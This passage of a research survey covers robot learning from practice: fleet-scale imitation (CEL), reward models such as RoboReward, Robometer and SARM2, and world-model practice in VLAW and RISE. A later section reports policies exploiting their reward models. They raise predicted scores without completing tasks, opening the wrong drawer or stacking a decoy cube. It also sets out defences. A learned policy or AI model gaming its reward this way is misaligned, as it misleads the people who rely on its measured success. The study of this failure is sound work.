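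| Phone charger | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Phone box | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

With the largest fleet for each task, success ranged from 93.3% to 99.2% and averaged 97.3%. Differences between neighbouring fleet sizes are often small enough to be due to chance, but the phone box task improved clearly, from 16 failures with 16 robots to two with 96. The smallest fleet finished below the starting policy on every task, although the drops on flowers and T-shirts could be due to chance.

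Six human teleoperators averaged 80.7% on the same tasks. On the phone box, their scores ranged from 5 to 19 successes out of 20, so the best operators came close to the final policy. The team did not report throughput, and the method does not favour faster successes over slower ones.

### More robots or more data?

Each robot practised for about seven to eight hours regardless of fleet size, so ninety-six robots supplied about six times as much data as sixteen. No experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience* separates the effect of the extra data from the effect of the extra robots.

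To separate them, the team could let 16 robots practise six times as long, but it would also have to change how CEL stores episodes. CEL keeps only recent successes and has room for about 49 minutes of recordings per robot, so over two days 16 robots would overwrite most of what they had collected.

Some results hint that the amount of data and the variety of robots both matter. HG-DAgger with a single robot lowered success on the stool from 63.3% to 1.7%, which the team suspects was due to overfitting to one robot and one operator, but the single robot also supplied the least data. On the phone box, pooling the data from several HG-DAgger runs gave 79.2%, while the best single run reached 67.5%. This suggests that more data helps, though the pooled data may also have come from a wider range of robots.

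### How much the retrieval matters

The team tested variations of CEL on the phone box with 16 robots. The standard version rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. Performance fell to 64.2% when training drew on all successes equally, and to 57.5% without the extra second on either side of each match.

One possible reason is that the closest match to a failing movement is a successful one that looks almost the same. In the earlier example of the crooked grip, a failed attempt to lower the object resembles an attempt that succeeded by luck more than it resembles regripping. The useful action may come just before or after the matching stretch.

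CEL was also sensitive to its settings. Success fell to 70.8% when priorities faded somewhat faster and to 75.0% when the robots received new policies five times as often. Four of the six variations performed worse than the starting policy. Each result comes from one trained policy, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The result for equal sampling also conflicts with the team's theory, which predicts that imitating the policy's own successes helps even without retrieval. The proof covers one small update on successes from the current policy, while the real system makes thousands of updates on successes, some of which come from older versions of the policy.

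### The comparison with RECAP

CEL scored higher on all five tasks than the team's version of RECAP, which averaged 85.8% and reached 75.0% on the phone box. But RECAP had far less new data. For the phone box, it trained on 458 new episodes, while the 96 robots recorded 9,834 for CEL. RECAP also trained on 978 earlier episodes with human corrections, which CEL did not use.

It is fairer to compare RECAP with CEL's smaller fleets. CEL reached 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight. The 96 robots recorded about 102 episodes each, and at that rate the smaller fleets would have recorded about 410 and 820 episodes in total. RECAP did at least as well with a similar amount of new data, although it also had the older corrections.

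The team also tested a version of Physical Intelligence's RL Token method. On the phone box it reached 85.0%, close to CEL's result with 16 robots, using one robot and about 40 episodes, with a person in control about 40% of the time. CEL's advantage is that it can use a great deal of robot time to improve reliability without experts at the controls, but it needs a large fleet to do so.

### Imitating successes or learning values

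Earlier studies had given little reason to expect such large gains from imitating successes. In 2024, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues found in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* that imitating a policy's own rollouts improved performance by only about 10%, and that collecting more human data often helped much more.

*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) compared such imitation with value learning on six simulated tasks. The starting policies succeeded 30% to 65% of the time. In each of 10 to 20 rounds, the researchers typically collected 200 rollouts with the current policy, then retrained it on all the data so far. Imitating only the successes helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Using a Q-function trained on both successes and failures led to much better results and benefited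 more from larger batches of rollouts.

The way the policy used the Q-function mattered too. In the successful version, the policy proposed several actions at each step and the robot took the one with the highest Q-value. Weighting the training examples by advantage, as AWR does, did not improve the policy on any of the six tasks.

Dong and colleagues trained a real arm to hang a roll of tape on a hook, starting with five demonstrations and running three rounds of 30 rollouts. The value-guided policy's success rate improved by 30%, while imitating successful rollouts brought no improvement.

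These findings conflict less with CEL than they seem to. CEL also did badly when it imitated all successes equally, so both studies suggest that selecting successes isn't enough. CEL's retrieval partly substitutes for a value function by directing training towards the moments where the policy tends to fail, but unlike a Q-function, it can't distinguish a good action from a lucky one.

Repetition can make up for some of that. In the crooked-grip example, one round of imitating successes raised the success rate from 60% to 65%. A second round, which imitates the new policy's successes, raises it to 71%, and a third raises it to 76%. After ten rounds it is about 90%, the most this example allows. Each round multiplies the odds of regripping by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. An accurate value function could reach that success rate in one round.

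This arithmetic assumes that each round trains only on the latest policy's successes. CEL comes fairly close, because it discards old episodes and sends out a new policy every 500 training steps. Dong and colleagues kept the data from every round, so the behavior of earlier policies stayed in the training set. The arithmetic also assumes that the policy sometimes tries the better action. A policy cloned from five demonstrations may never do so, whereas CEL began with a VLA that had already learned from many expert corrections.

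The amount of data probably explains part of the difference in the real-world tests, since CEL also failed with small fleets. It can't explain everything, because imitation levelled off in simulation even with thousands of rollouts. The most useful missing test would be to train a Q-function on the recordings from CEL's 96 robots, including the failed actions that CEL throws away.

### The work left for people

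CEL does not need an expert to control the robots, but someone still has to label every episode and put the objects back. The 96 robots completed about 24 episodes a minute, so the fleet needed a label and a reset about every two and a half seconds. On average, 31 robots were not moving, many of them presumably waiting for a reset. The team did not report how many operators did the labeling and resetting.

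The team replayed the run's timings as if every policy update had waited for an episode from each robot. In this replay, the fleet collected only 33% as many episodes as in the actual run, mostly because some robots waited much longer than others between attempts.

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people ran twelve robots. One stayed at the remote controls and took over when a policy got stuck. The other walked among the robots, reset the scenes and chose starting positions from which the policy often failed. On four tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 80% to 95% of the time, with 1.7 to 4.2 times the throughput of the starting policy. If one person could also reset the phone boxes for twelve robots, CEL's 96 robots would need eight people on the floor.

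Some newer systems try to automate the reset. *RADAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model to plan the task in reverse, undoing the last step first. If the robot completes the task but fails to undo it, the system keeps the task recording and discards the reset recording, but the scene remains disturbed.

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs, build the reset routine and the success check for each task with some human feedback. They then improve the policy without human help. On tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, the policies reached 99% success with up to eight retries per trial. Using eight robots instead of one shortened the work on pin insertion from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. But each robot moved for a smaller share of the time, because its agent spent more time reading about the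 other agents' work. The cost of running the AI models also grew faster than the number of robots.

### FIND: choosing the next task instead of resetting

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most resets by letting the robot practise whatever tasks the last attempt made possible. Its system, FIND, runs one arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing the drawer. MT-Opt and RoboCat had also used one task to set up the next, but FIND adds a general vision-language model that identifies from the scene which tasks the robot could attempt.

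Among those tasks, FIND is more likely to choose the ones with low recent success rates. If p is the success rate over a task's last 20 attempts, the task's weight is 1 − p, with a small minimum so that the robot still occasionally practises what it does well. If the robot can either open the drawer, which works 90% of the time, or hang up the mug, which works 40%, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, and FIND chooses the mug 86% of the time. A task the robot could never do would get the highest weight, so the method depends on a starting policy with some skill at every task.

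After each attempt, the same model compares images from before and after and classifies the attempt as a success or failure. The result serves as the reward and updates p. The policy is a frozen VLA with a small residual policy that proposes corrections. The robot uses these corrections only when a critic predicts they will help.

The success rate, judged by people and averaged over five training runs, rose from 55% to 71.9%. The improvement was much smaller when Fang and colleagues removed either the preference for weak tasks or the critic's check on corrections.

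They compared five vision-language models on 100 scenes and 100 pairs of images. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, chose a feasible task 96% of the time and judged every outcome correctly. The others judged 95% to 98% of outcomes correctly.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people had to step in 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. In seven, objects were stuck together or hard to separate, and in two, an object was out of reach. Most of these positions were rare in the training data, so the robot got stuck where it most needed practice.

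This takes far less human work than a reset after every attempt, but the tasks are much simpler than CEL's. People wrote the task list and chose tasks that undo one another. To practise packing a phone box this way, a robot would also have to learn to unpack it.

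## RoboReward, Robometer and SPIRAL: reward models in place of human labels

CEL's 96 robots needed a human verdict about every two and a half seconds. RECAP also needs a person to label each episode, and HIL-SERL needs a new classifier for nearly every task. Several groups have tried to build a single reward model that can score an attempt at any task from a video and the instruction, so that a new task needs no new labels. By 2026, a robot arm could learn a short task from such a model's scores in about 45 minutes. But these models still score some failures as successes, and policies trained with them learn to produce those failures more often.

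The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts robots with language models, which can improve by training on their own answers when a program can check which are correct. No ready-made program can check whether a towel is folded, so a robot's progress depends on a judge that reliably recognises success.

### Counting the steps left

Every demonstration comes with a free label for each frame, the number of steps until the task is finished. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, turned this number into a reward. They did the work at Google DeepMind and completed it in April 2024. They took a vision-language model with three billion parameters and trained it both to copy demonstrations and to predict how many steps remained until the robot reached the goal. If d is that prediction, the reward for one step is

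r = d(before the step) − d(after the step).

The attempt counts as a success once d falls to a very small number.

Suppose a robot is about to push a peg into a socket and the model predicts 10 more steps. If the robot drops the peg and the prediction jumps to 60, the reward for that step is −50. Picking the peg up again recovers some of this. Without discounting, the rewards for an episode add up to the prediction at the start minus the prediction at the end, so the robot gains nothing by repeatedly approaching the goal and backing away. The team discounted later rewards, so this holds only roughly.

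The negative of d is the demonstrators' value function. The team freezes d during practice, so it keeps measuring progress by the demonstrators' standard even after the policy outperforms them, and it can serve as a fixed reward model.

In the main real-world test, robots pushed coloured blocks to places named in an instruction. One operator supervised three or four robots for about 20 hours, stepping in mainly when a block fell off the table or the blocks needed shuffling. The success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%, although practice added only about 3% more episodes. A policy that started with a fifth of the demonstrations and then practised did far better than one trained by behaviour cloning on four-fifths of them.

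The team then replaced the blocks with a toy banana, which appeared nowhere in the robot data and tends to spin when the robot pushes it in the wrong place. Two robots practised for about eight hours, and the success rate rose from 63% to 85%. The reward model could judge an unfamiliar object largely because of its pretraining on images and text. In simulation, a reward model without such pretraining hardly helped when demonstrations were scarce.

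Cameras can easily show blocks and bananas on a table, but in a simulated insertion task they could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team added a reward bonus from the simulator. The number of steps left is also undefined in an episode that never reaches its goal, and a model that judges episodes needs to recognise those failures.

### RoboReward: failures made from successes

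Public robot data contains few failures. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, consists mostly of tasks done correctly, and a model trained only on such videos could give everything full marks. For RoboReward, released in January 2026, Lee and colleagues made failures out of the successes in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove".
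- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

RoboReward gives each episode a single score for its final state, from 1 (no visible progress) to 5 (complete success). A 2 means very little progress, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, and a 4 means that one minor requirement is missing. Language models wrote the altered instructions and discarded examples whose score did not fit the video. The team added attempts by real policies from RoboArena, a project in which people test and score policies. They then trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with four and eight billion parameters, on a total of about 45,000 examples.

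The artificial failures made the smaller model's scores much more accurate. On the team's benchmark, its scores were off by 0.85 levels on average, compared with 1.08 without the shortened videos and 1.45 without any artificial failures.

The benchmark has 2,831 episodes, and a person checked the score of each one. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on it, including these seven:

| Model | Average error, all sources | Average error, RoboArena only |
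|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before RoboReward training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The RoboArena column is the fairer test, because RoboArena contains real attempts that people scored. The other sources use the same kinds of artificial failure as RoboReward's training data, and GPT-5 mini helped check them, which may favour both models. On RoboArena, training reduced the error of the eight-billion-parameter model only from 0.85 to 0.77. The general models in this test all date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, judged all 100 outcomes correctly in FIND's much simpler test.

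Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. They used DSRL, a learning method that leaves the policy's network unchanged and learns which starting noise to give it. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials for each task.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
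| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly improved the policy on both tasks. Training with a human judge worked better on both, but the gaps are small enough to be chance with 20 trials. Each policy practised for 6,000 steps in episodes of at most 70 steps, so the person had to judge at least 86 episodes per task. Automating this would save little work for one robot arm but much more for a fleet.

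Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically to reason about robots, made surprisingly basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed shut and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. The model's description of the failed attempt included the gripper closing on the handle and pulling, although the robot never grasped the handle. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in what usually happens in such videos.

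### Robometer: comparing attempts

RoboReward scores only the end of an episode. A model that scores every frame has to learn from labels for every frame, and these are easy to produce only for successes. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t can get a progress label of t/T. But if a robot carries a marker most of the way to a pen holder and drops it, the last frame could reasonably get 0, 0.3 or 0.6, and the right label may depend on whether the marker rolls away or lands within reach. Most developers of reward models have therefore left unlabelled failures out of their training data.

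When every training video ends in success and its progress labels rise steadily, a network can predict the labels well by learning what the later part of each task looks like. It does not need to detect that the marker has fallen, so it learns little about failure from progress labels alone.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, got round this by adding comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for simulated robots. Nobody needs to put a number on the dropped marker to know that a successful attempt was better. Robometer sees two videos with one instruction and predicts which video carries it out better. The researchers built the pairs automatically:

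- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts to which people had given different scores;
- a video of the requested task and a video of another task, which also gets a progress label of 0 throughout;
- a video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

Robometer trains its network on the sum of three losses, for progress, success and preference. If P is the probability the network assigns to the better video, the preference loss is −log P. For progress, the network predicts probabilities for ten levels between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. An unlabelled failure has no progress target, so it affects the reward only because the same network produces both the comparison and the progress score.

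To see what each ingredient contributed, the researchers trained three versions and tested them on scenes none of them had seen:

| Training | Scores rise over time in successful videos (maximum 1) | Scores rank better attempts higher (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed episodes | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 |

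The second measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order and 0.64 means 82%. All three versions look equally good in the first column, so a test on successful videos would not have shown how badly the progress-only model ranked failures.

Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, has over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people and simulated attempts. The test set of unseen scenes has 976 episodes from three institutions, and three of its six robot types (counting human hands as one) are missing from the training data. RoboReward's smaller model scored 0.50 for ranking on this test set. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on RBM-1M, so about two-thirds of its lead came from the larger dataset.

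Liang and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with DSRL. With Robometer, success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes; with RoboReward's smaller model, it rose to 55%. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the models on the bowl task could be chance, but the difference on the pot task is too large to be. The reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success and when the next stage started, so people only had to reset the scene. RoboReward typically erred by giving the maximum score when the robot moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error.

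### SARM2 and SPIRAL: long tasks in stages

Robometer uses only eight frames from the whole attempt so far, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss key events in very long episodes. For tasks lasting minutes, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built *SARM2*, a reward model that splits tasks into stages. An earlier version, SARM, needed people to mark the stages separately for each task. SARM2 instead uses a shared list of 21 basic actions, such as picking up, folding, inserting and wiping, which make up more than 90% of the working time in a set of 100 tasks.

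One network uses about six seconds of video from three cameras, along with the joint positions, to identify which of these actions is under way. A second network then estimates what fraction of the episode is left, as RECAP's value function does. This second network has ten small subnetworks and uses two at a time. The current action influences which two, so judging whether cloth is flat can involve different calculations from judging whether a board is clean. The first network identifies the action correctly 85% of the time overall, ranging from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella.

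Chen and colleagues report that SARM2's error is 80% lower than that of the strongest alternatives. This is roughly right for Robometer as released, which had a mean squared error of 0.093 compared with SARM2's 0.020, but SARM2 had trained on the ten test tasks and Robometer had not. ReWiND, a simpler model that trained on the same tasks, had an error of 0.036, so SARM2's was 44% lower. SARM2 is general in that one model covers ten tasks, but the team did not test it on tasks outside its training data.

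SPIRAL is the practice loop built around this model:

1. A VLA clones demonstrations of the task, 20 hours for folding shorts and 10 for cleaning a whiteboard.
2. A small residual policy trains offline on the demonstrations with SARM2's rewards.
3. People go through about 100 rollouts of the cloned policy and mark each stretch as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. This takes two to three hours per task. The team fine-tunes the reward model on the result.
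4. The robot records up to 100 new rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the residual policy trains again. This stage repeats without further labels, though someone still has to reset the scene.

The table shows the number of successes after each kind of training. All three practice runs started from the policy in the second row and lasted three rounds.

| Training | Shorts, starting flat | Shorts, starting crumpled | Whiteboard |
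|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| Offline training with SARM2 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Practice with human outcome labels | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Practice with fine-tuned Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| Practice with SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

The paper's main figures, 58% to 100% on shorts and 50% to 90% on the whiteboard, compare the second row with the last and leave out the crumpled shorts. Across all tasks, practice with SARM2 succeeded in 38 of 44 trials, compared with 28 for Robometer and 20 for human outcome labels. SARM2's lead over Robometer could be due to chance on any single task, but probably isn't overall.

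Crumpled shorts remained difficult because the reward model often failed to detect whether the cloth was getting flatter. While the shorts were still in a heap, the reward stayed constant or varied at random.

### What dense reward adds to an outcome label

The robot learned more from an imperfect reward model than from a person's correct labels, probably because of credit assignment. Folding crumpled shorts can take four minutes, or up to 144 action chunks. With only 100 rollouts per round and one label per episode, the critic is unlikely to learn which chunks mattered. A dense reward, which scores every step, marks the moment when the fold went wrong.

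Outcome labels can be enough when there is more data. RECAP and LWD both used them to learn tasks lasting several minutes, but RECAP's value function had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and LWD had 652 hours of recordings before its robots started practising. A simulated test by Liang and colleagues also suggests that dense reward mainly reduces the amount of practice needed. The test used two unfamiliar tasks that a policy could eventually master from a correct success signal alone. With a version of Robometer as the reward, the policy needed a quarter to a half as much practice.

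The scores don't have to be very accurate to help. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three models, one to pick which of two frames is closer to the goal, one to rate progress on eleven levels and one to detect completion. All three improved a policy in simulation, and the progress model helped most, even though it chose the exact level only 14% of the time and came within two levels only 51% of the time. These figures understate its accuracy, because the "correct" level was just the time elapsed in the video.

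Even a single score at the end of an episode works better with several levels than with two. When Lee and colleagues trained reward models for three simulated tasks, policies learned much faster if the model gave a five-level score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. One possible reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success changes a five-level score by only one level.

Dense reward can also specify how a task should be done. In SPIRAL's whiteboard task, the behavior-cloned policy sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand, so the board tilted with every stroke. The board still got cleaner, so the attempt would have counted as a success under an outcome label. The annotators marked these stretches as adjustment, which receives zero reward, and after practice the policy stopped using that grip.

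That example also shows a weakness in SPIRAL's comparison with human labels. SARM2 and the fine-tuned Robometer had both learned from hours of detailed human annotation, which the run with outcome labels did not use. The result therefore suggests that a small amount of detailed labelling works better than labelling the outcome of every episode, but it provides little evidence about whether robots can learn without human labelling.

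### The arithmetic of false successes

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still fill the training data with them if the policy is weak. Suppose that 10% of attempts succeed, and that the judge accepts every success but also 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 real successes and 45 of the 900 failures. The share of false successes is

45 / (100 + 45) = 31%.

With the same judge, the share depends heavily on how good the policy already is:

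| Policy's success rate | False share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 71% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

This is one reason to start with demonstrations, as nearly all these systems do. In this kind of filtering, rejecting a success usually does less harm than accepting a failure, because it only loses an example.

The effect of further rounds depends on whether the judge's errors are random. A policy that perfectly copies the mix of attempts the judge accepts would succeed 69% of the time after one round. If the judge accepts a random 5% of failures, the next round filters out most of the remaining ones, and success rises to 98%. But suppose the 45 accepted failures are all of one kind, such as picking up the wrong object, and the judge always accepts that kind. The new policy then makes this mistake 31% of the time and the judge accepts every attempt, so the measured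 success rate is 100% while the true rate stays at 69% in every later round.

Real judges both reject successes and accept failures. In the *CriticHack* experiments, where a simulated robot has to open the middle one of several drawers, Luo and colleagues evaluated the test that Robometer's own practice method uses to end an episode. The test accepted 73% of real successes and 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Their starting policy opened the right drawer 17% of the time and the wrong one 14% of the time. If the test accepted that policy's attempts at the same rates, it would accept about as many wrong drawers as right ones.

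### Policies that exploit their judges

Several groups measured this kind of exploitation in 2026 by comparing reward models' scores with the simulator's record. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a nut-assembly task with a general vision-language model as its only source of reward. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5 and Gemini models, whose scores rose as policies found behaviour that looked like progress.

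*SOLE-R1* also lists the errors that made this possible. The judges missed brief events, misread objects partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when a task only looked nearly finished, for example because two parts were lined up. The paper's own reward model, trained to reason about robot videos, usually failed differently, often by giving scores too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. Such scores waste practice but don't teach the robot a wrong behaviour.

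In these cases, counting real successes would have revealed the problem. It is harder to notice when success also rises. In the drawer experiment, training on Robometer increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in RoboReward's larger model, which gave successes and wrong-drawer attempts the same average score, 0.95. Training on it raised wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 26%.

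In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. When the decoy was in that position, training on Robometer's scores raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, training eliminated wrong stacks and raised the success rate to 88%.

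### Defences

RoboReward and Robometer were both trained on examples of failure made by pairing videos with the wrong instructions, but both still confused the drawers. One likely reason is that many of the mismatches are obvious, so a model can reject them without identifying which drawer the instruction means. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still rated videos of the middle one higher. They recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

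Recordings of real failures should also help. The AGIBOT WORLD 2026 Theme 3 dataset, which AgiBot released in September 2026, includes labels for events within each episode. The labels mark 98,159 task steps as completed or not, and identify 5,795 stretches in which something had gone wrong, 26,493 disturbances and 10,684 human interventions. Labels like these show when a failure began, which Robometer's comparisons of whole attempts do not. But the dataset covers only 14 tasks, so a general model would still have to apply what it learned to very different failures.

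*From Demonstrations to Rewards* uses demonstrations of the task to improve the judge's prompt, without changing the judge's network. This needs no labels for failures, but someone has to provide the demonstrations.

Luo and colleagues tried to fix the reward, but several simple ideas failed. Stopping training earlier reduced wrong-drawer failures, but it also reduced the benefits of training. They also tried subtracting the score Robometer gave for the wrong drawer's instruction, but wrong-drawer attempts still scored higher than successes. Giving no reward whenever another object moved didn't work either, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

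In the repair that worked, a program runs after each attempt and moves every object that the instruction doesn't mention back to its starting position in the simulator. It then renders the images again and passes them to Robometer. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, and the attempt gets a low reward. In the stacking task, this eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials, compared with 24% for the original reward, and the success rates were about the same.

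A robot practising in the real world can't reset its images this way. Its operators can still apply Luo and colleagues' rule about average scores before training, by labelling between 120 and 512 rollouts of the starting policy. This is far less work than labelling the 5,040 episodes in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs, but people still have to label a few hundred rollouts for a new task before they can trust the reward model with it.

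## VLAW and RISE: practice inside a learned model of the world

Reward models can do much of the scoring, but on most tasks someone still has to put the objects back after each attempt. In 2026, several groups moved part of the practice off the robot. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after a given sequence of actions, and let the policy practise on the predictions.

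The policy receives a real camera image and outputs an action chunk. The world model takes both and generates the next second or so of video. The policy then acts on the generated frames, and this loop can run for as long as the researchers want without moving the robot. A reward model or value function scores the result. These episodes, called synthetic or imagined, need no operator or resets, but they are only as accurate as the world model's predictions.

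### VLAW: correcting the world model with real failures

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between real and synthetic practice. The team used one robot arm and started with π0.5, which it had fine-tuned on 25 demonstrations of each task. Each round has four steps:

1. The arm runs the current policy 50 times on each task. A person resets the scene and records success or failure.
2. The team trains the world model on all the rollouts so far, mixed with DROID, the public dataset it first learned from. In the first round, the team also trains a reward model on the recorded outcomes.
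3. Starting from the first images of real episodes, the policy and the world model generate 500 synthetic episodes per task.
4. The reward model picks out the synthetic successes, and the policy imitates them together with the real ones.

The policy never trains on the failed rollouts, which help it only by making the world model more accurate. The reward model is a fine-tuned version of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the open model that Lee and colleagues also used to build the smaller RoboReward. It takes 16 frames of an episode and predicts whether the robot has carried out the instruction.

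The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task after two rounds. The middle column shows a policy that imitated only real successes, with the same number of real rollouts.

| Task | Starting policy | Real successes only | VLAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62% | 88% | 92% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| Erasing marks with a tissue | 46% | 76% | 86% |
| Scooping snacks into a bowl | 44% | 74% | 92% |
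| Drawing a circle | 22% | 56% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

Of the 40.8-point gain, 29.2 points came without synthetic data. The remaining 11.6 points are too many to be chance. After one round, VLAW averaged 74.4%, about the same as two rounds of imitating real successes. The synthetic episodes therefore helped roughly as much as another 50 real attempts per task.

Synthetic practice helps because a policy's actions vary from one attempt to the next. In one real episode, the arm failed to grasp the scoop. The policy and the world model could generate many more attempts from the same first image, some of which succeeded. But synthetic practice covers only actions that the policy sometimes produces, a limit it shares with RECAP.

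### When the world model predicts success too often

In demonstrations, a gripper that closes near an object nearly always picks it up. A world model trained mostly on demonstrations therefore tends to predict a successful grasp even when the gripper would have missed. Even a perfect reward model couldn't detect this error, because the generated video shows a finished task.

Guo and colleagues measured the problem by feeding recorded actions into the world model and comparing its predictions with what really happened. They used 50 short clips in which the robot touched or moved something, 20 of them failures. When fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, the world model predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. After training on the rollouts as well, it did so for only one. It also became slightly too pessimistic, predicting success for 26 of the 30 successful clips, down from 28.

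The reward model also made errors. In a sample of 40 episodes that people had labelled, its yes-or-no answers classified 8 of the 18 failures as successes. The team therefore counted an episode as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the number of false successes.

The table gives a rough estimate of the share of accepted synthetic episodes whose actions would have failed on the real robot. The estimate combines the two kinds of error and assumes that the policy would really succeed 46% of the time, that the error rates from these small samples hold for whole episodes, and that the two models err independently.

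| World model trained on | Perfect judge | Plain yes-or-no judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 41% | 50% |
| Demonstrations and rollouts | 6% | 45% |

Correcting the world model helps little if the judge accepts nearly half of the failures that the video shows correctly. The stricter threshold was therefore as necessary as the real rollouts. The true shares could also be higher than these, because both models may go wrong in the same scenes, such as when the gripper hides the object. VLAW's results on the real arm suggest that the remaining errors were tolerable on these five tasks.

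### RISE: looking a few seconds ahead

VLAW has to generate episodes of up to 20 seconds because its reward model judges whether the task is complete, and prediction errors build up over that time. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids long predictions by scoring each action chunk separately. It generates at most two chunks, or a little over three seconds of video, from any real image.

RISE has separate dynamics and value models. The dynamics model started as a general video generator and predicts the views from three cameras. It produces 25 frames per camera in under two seconds, while Cosmos, a larger alternative, takes more than ten minutes. The value model started as a copy of π0.5. It learns to predict how much of an episode has passed, which gives a smooth measure of progress. It also uses temporal-difference learning, with a final reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure,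 which makes it more sensitive to mistakes.

The advantage of a chunk is

A = (average value of the predicted frames) − (value now).

Suppose the value is 0.50 as the gripper approaches a brick. If the predicted frames show a firm grasp and their values average 0.56, the advantage is +0.06. If they show a miss and the average is 0.47, the advantage is −0.03. The team sorts advantages into ten levels and trains the policy with the level as an extra input, much as RECAP does with its two marks. During practice, the policy always receives the highest level as input, but each chunk is added to the training data with the level that matches its advantage.

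The team tested RISE on a two-armed robot. The table shows success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Method | Sorting bricks on a moving belt | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Cloning with human corrections | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| PPO on the real robot | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| DSRL on the real robot | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| RECAP | 50% | 40% | 60% |
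| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

RISE succeeded in 53 of 60 trials and RECAP in 30, a difference far too large to be chance. RECAP still did worse on the brick task when trained for longer. RISE begins with an offline stage nearly the same as the team's version of RECAP, then adds synthetic practice. The result therefore shows that this practice improved on one round of offline training, but not that it works better than further rounds on the real robot, which is how Physical Intelligence uses RECAP.

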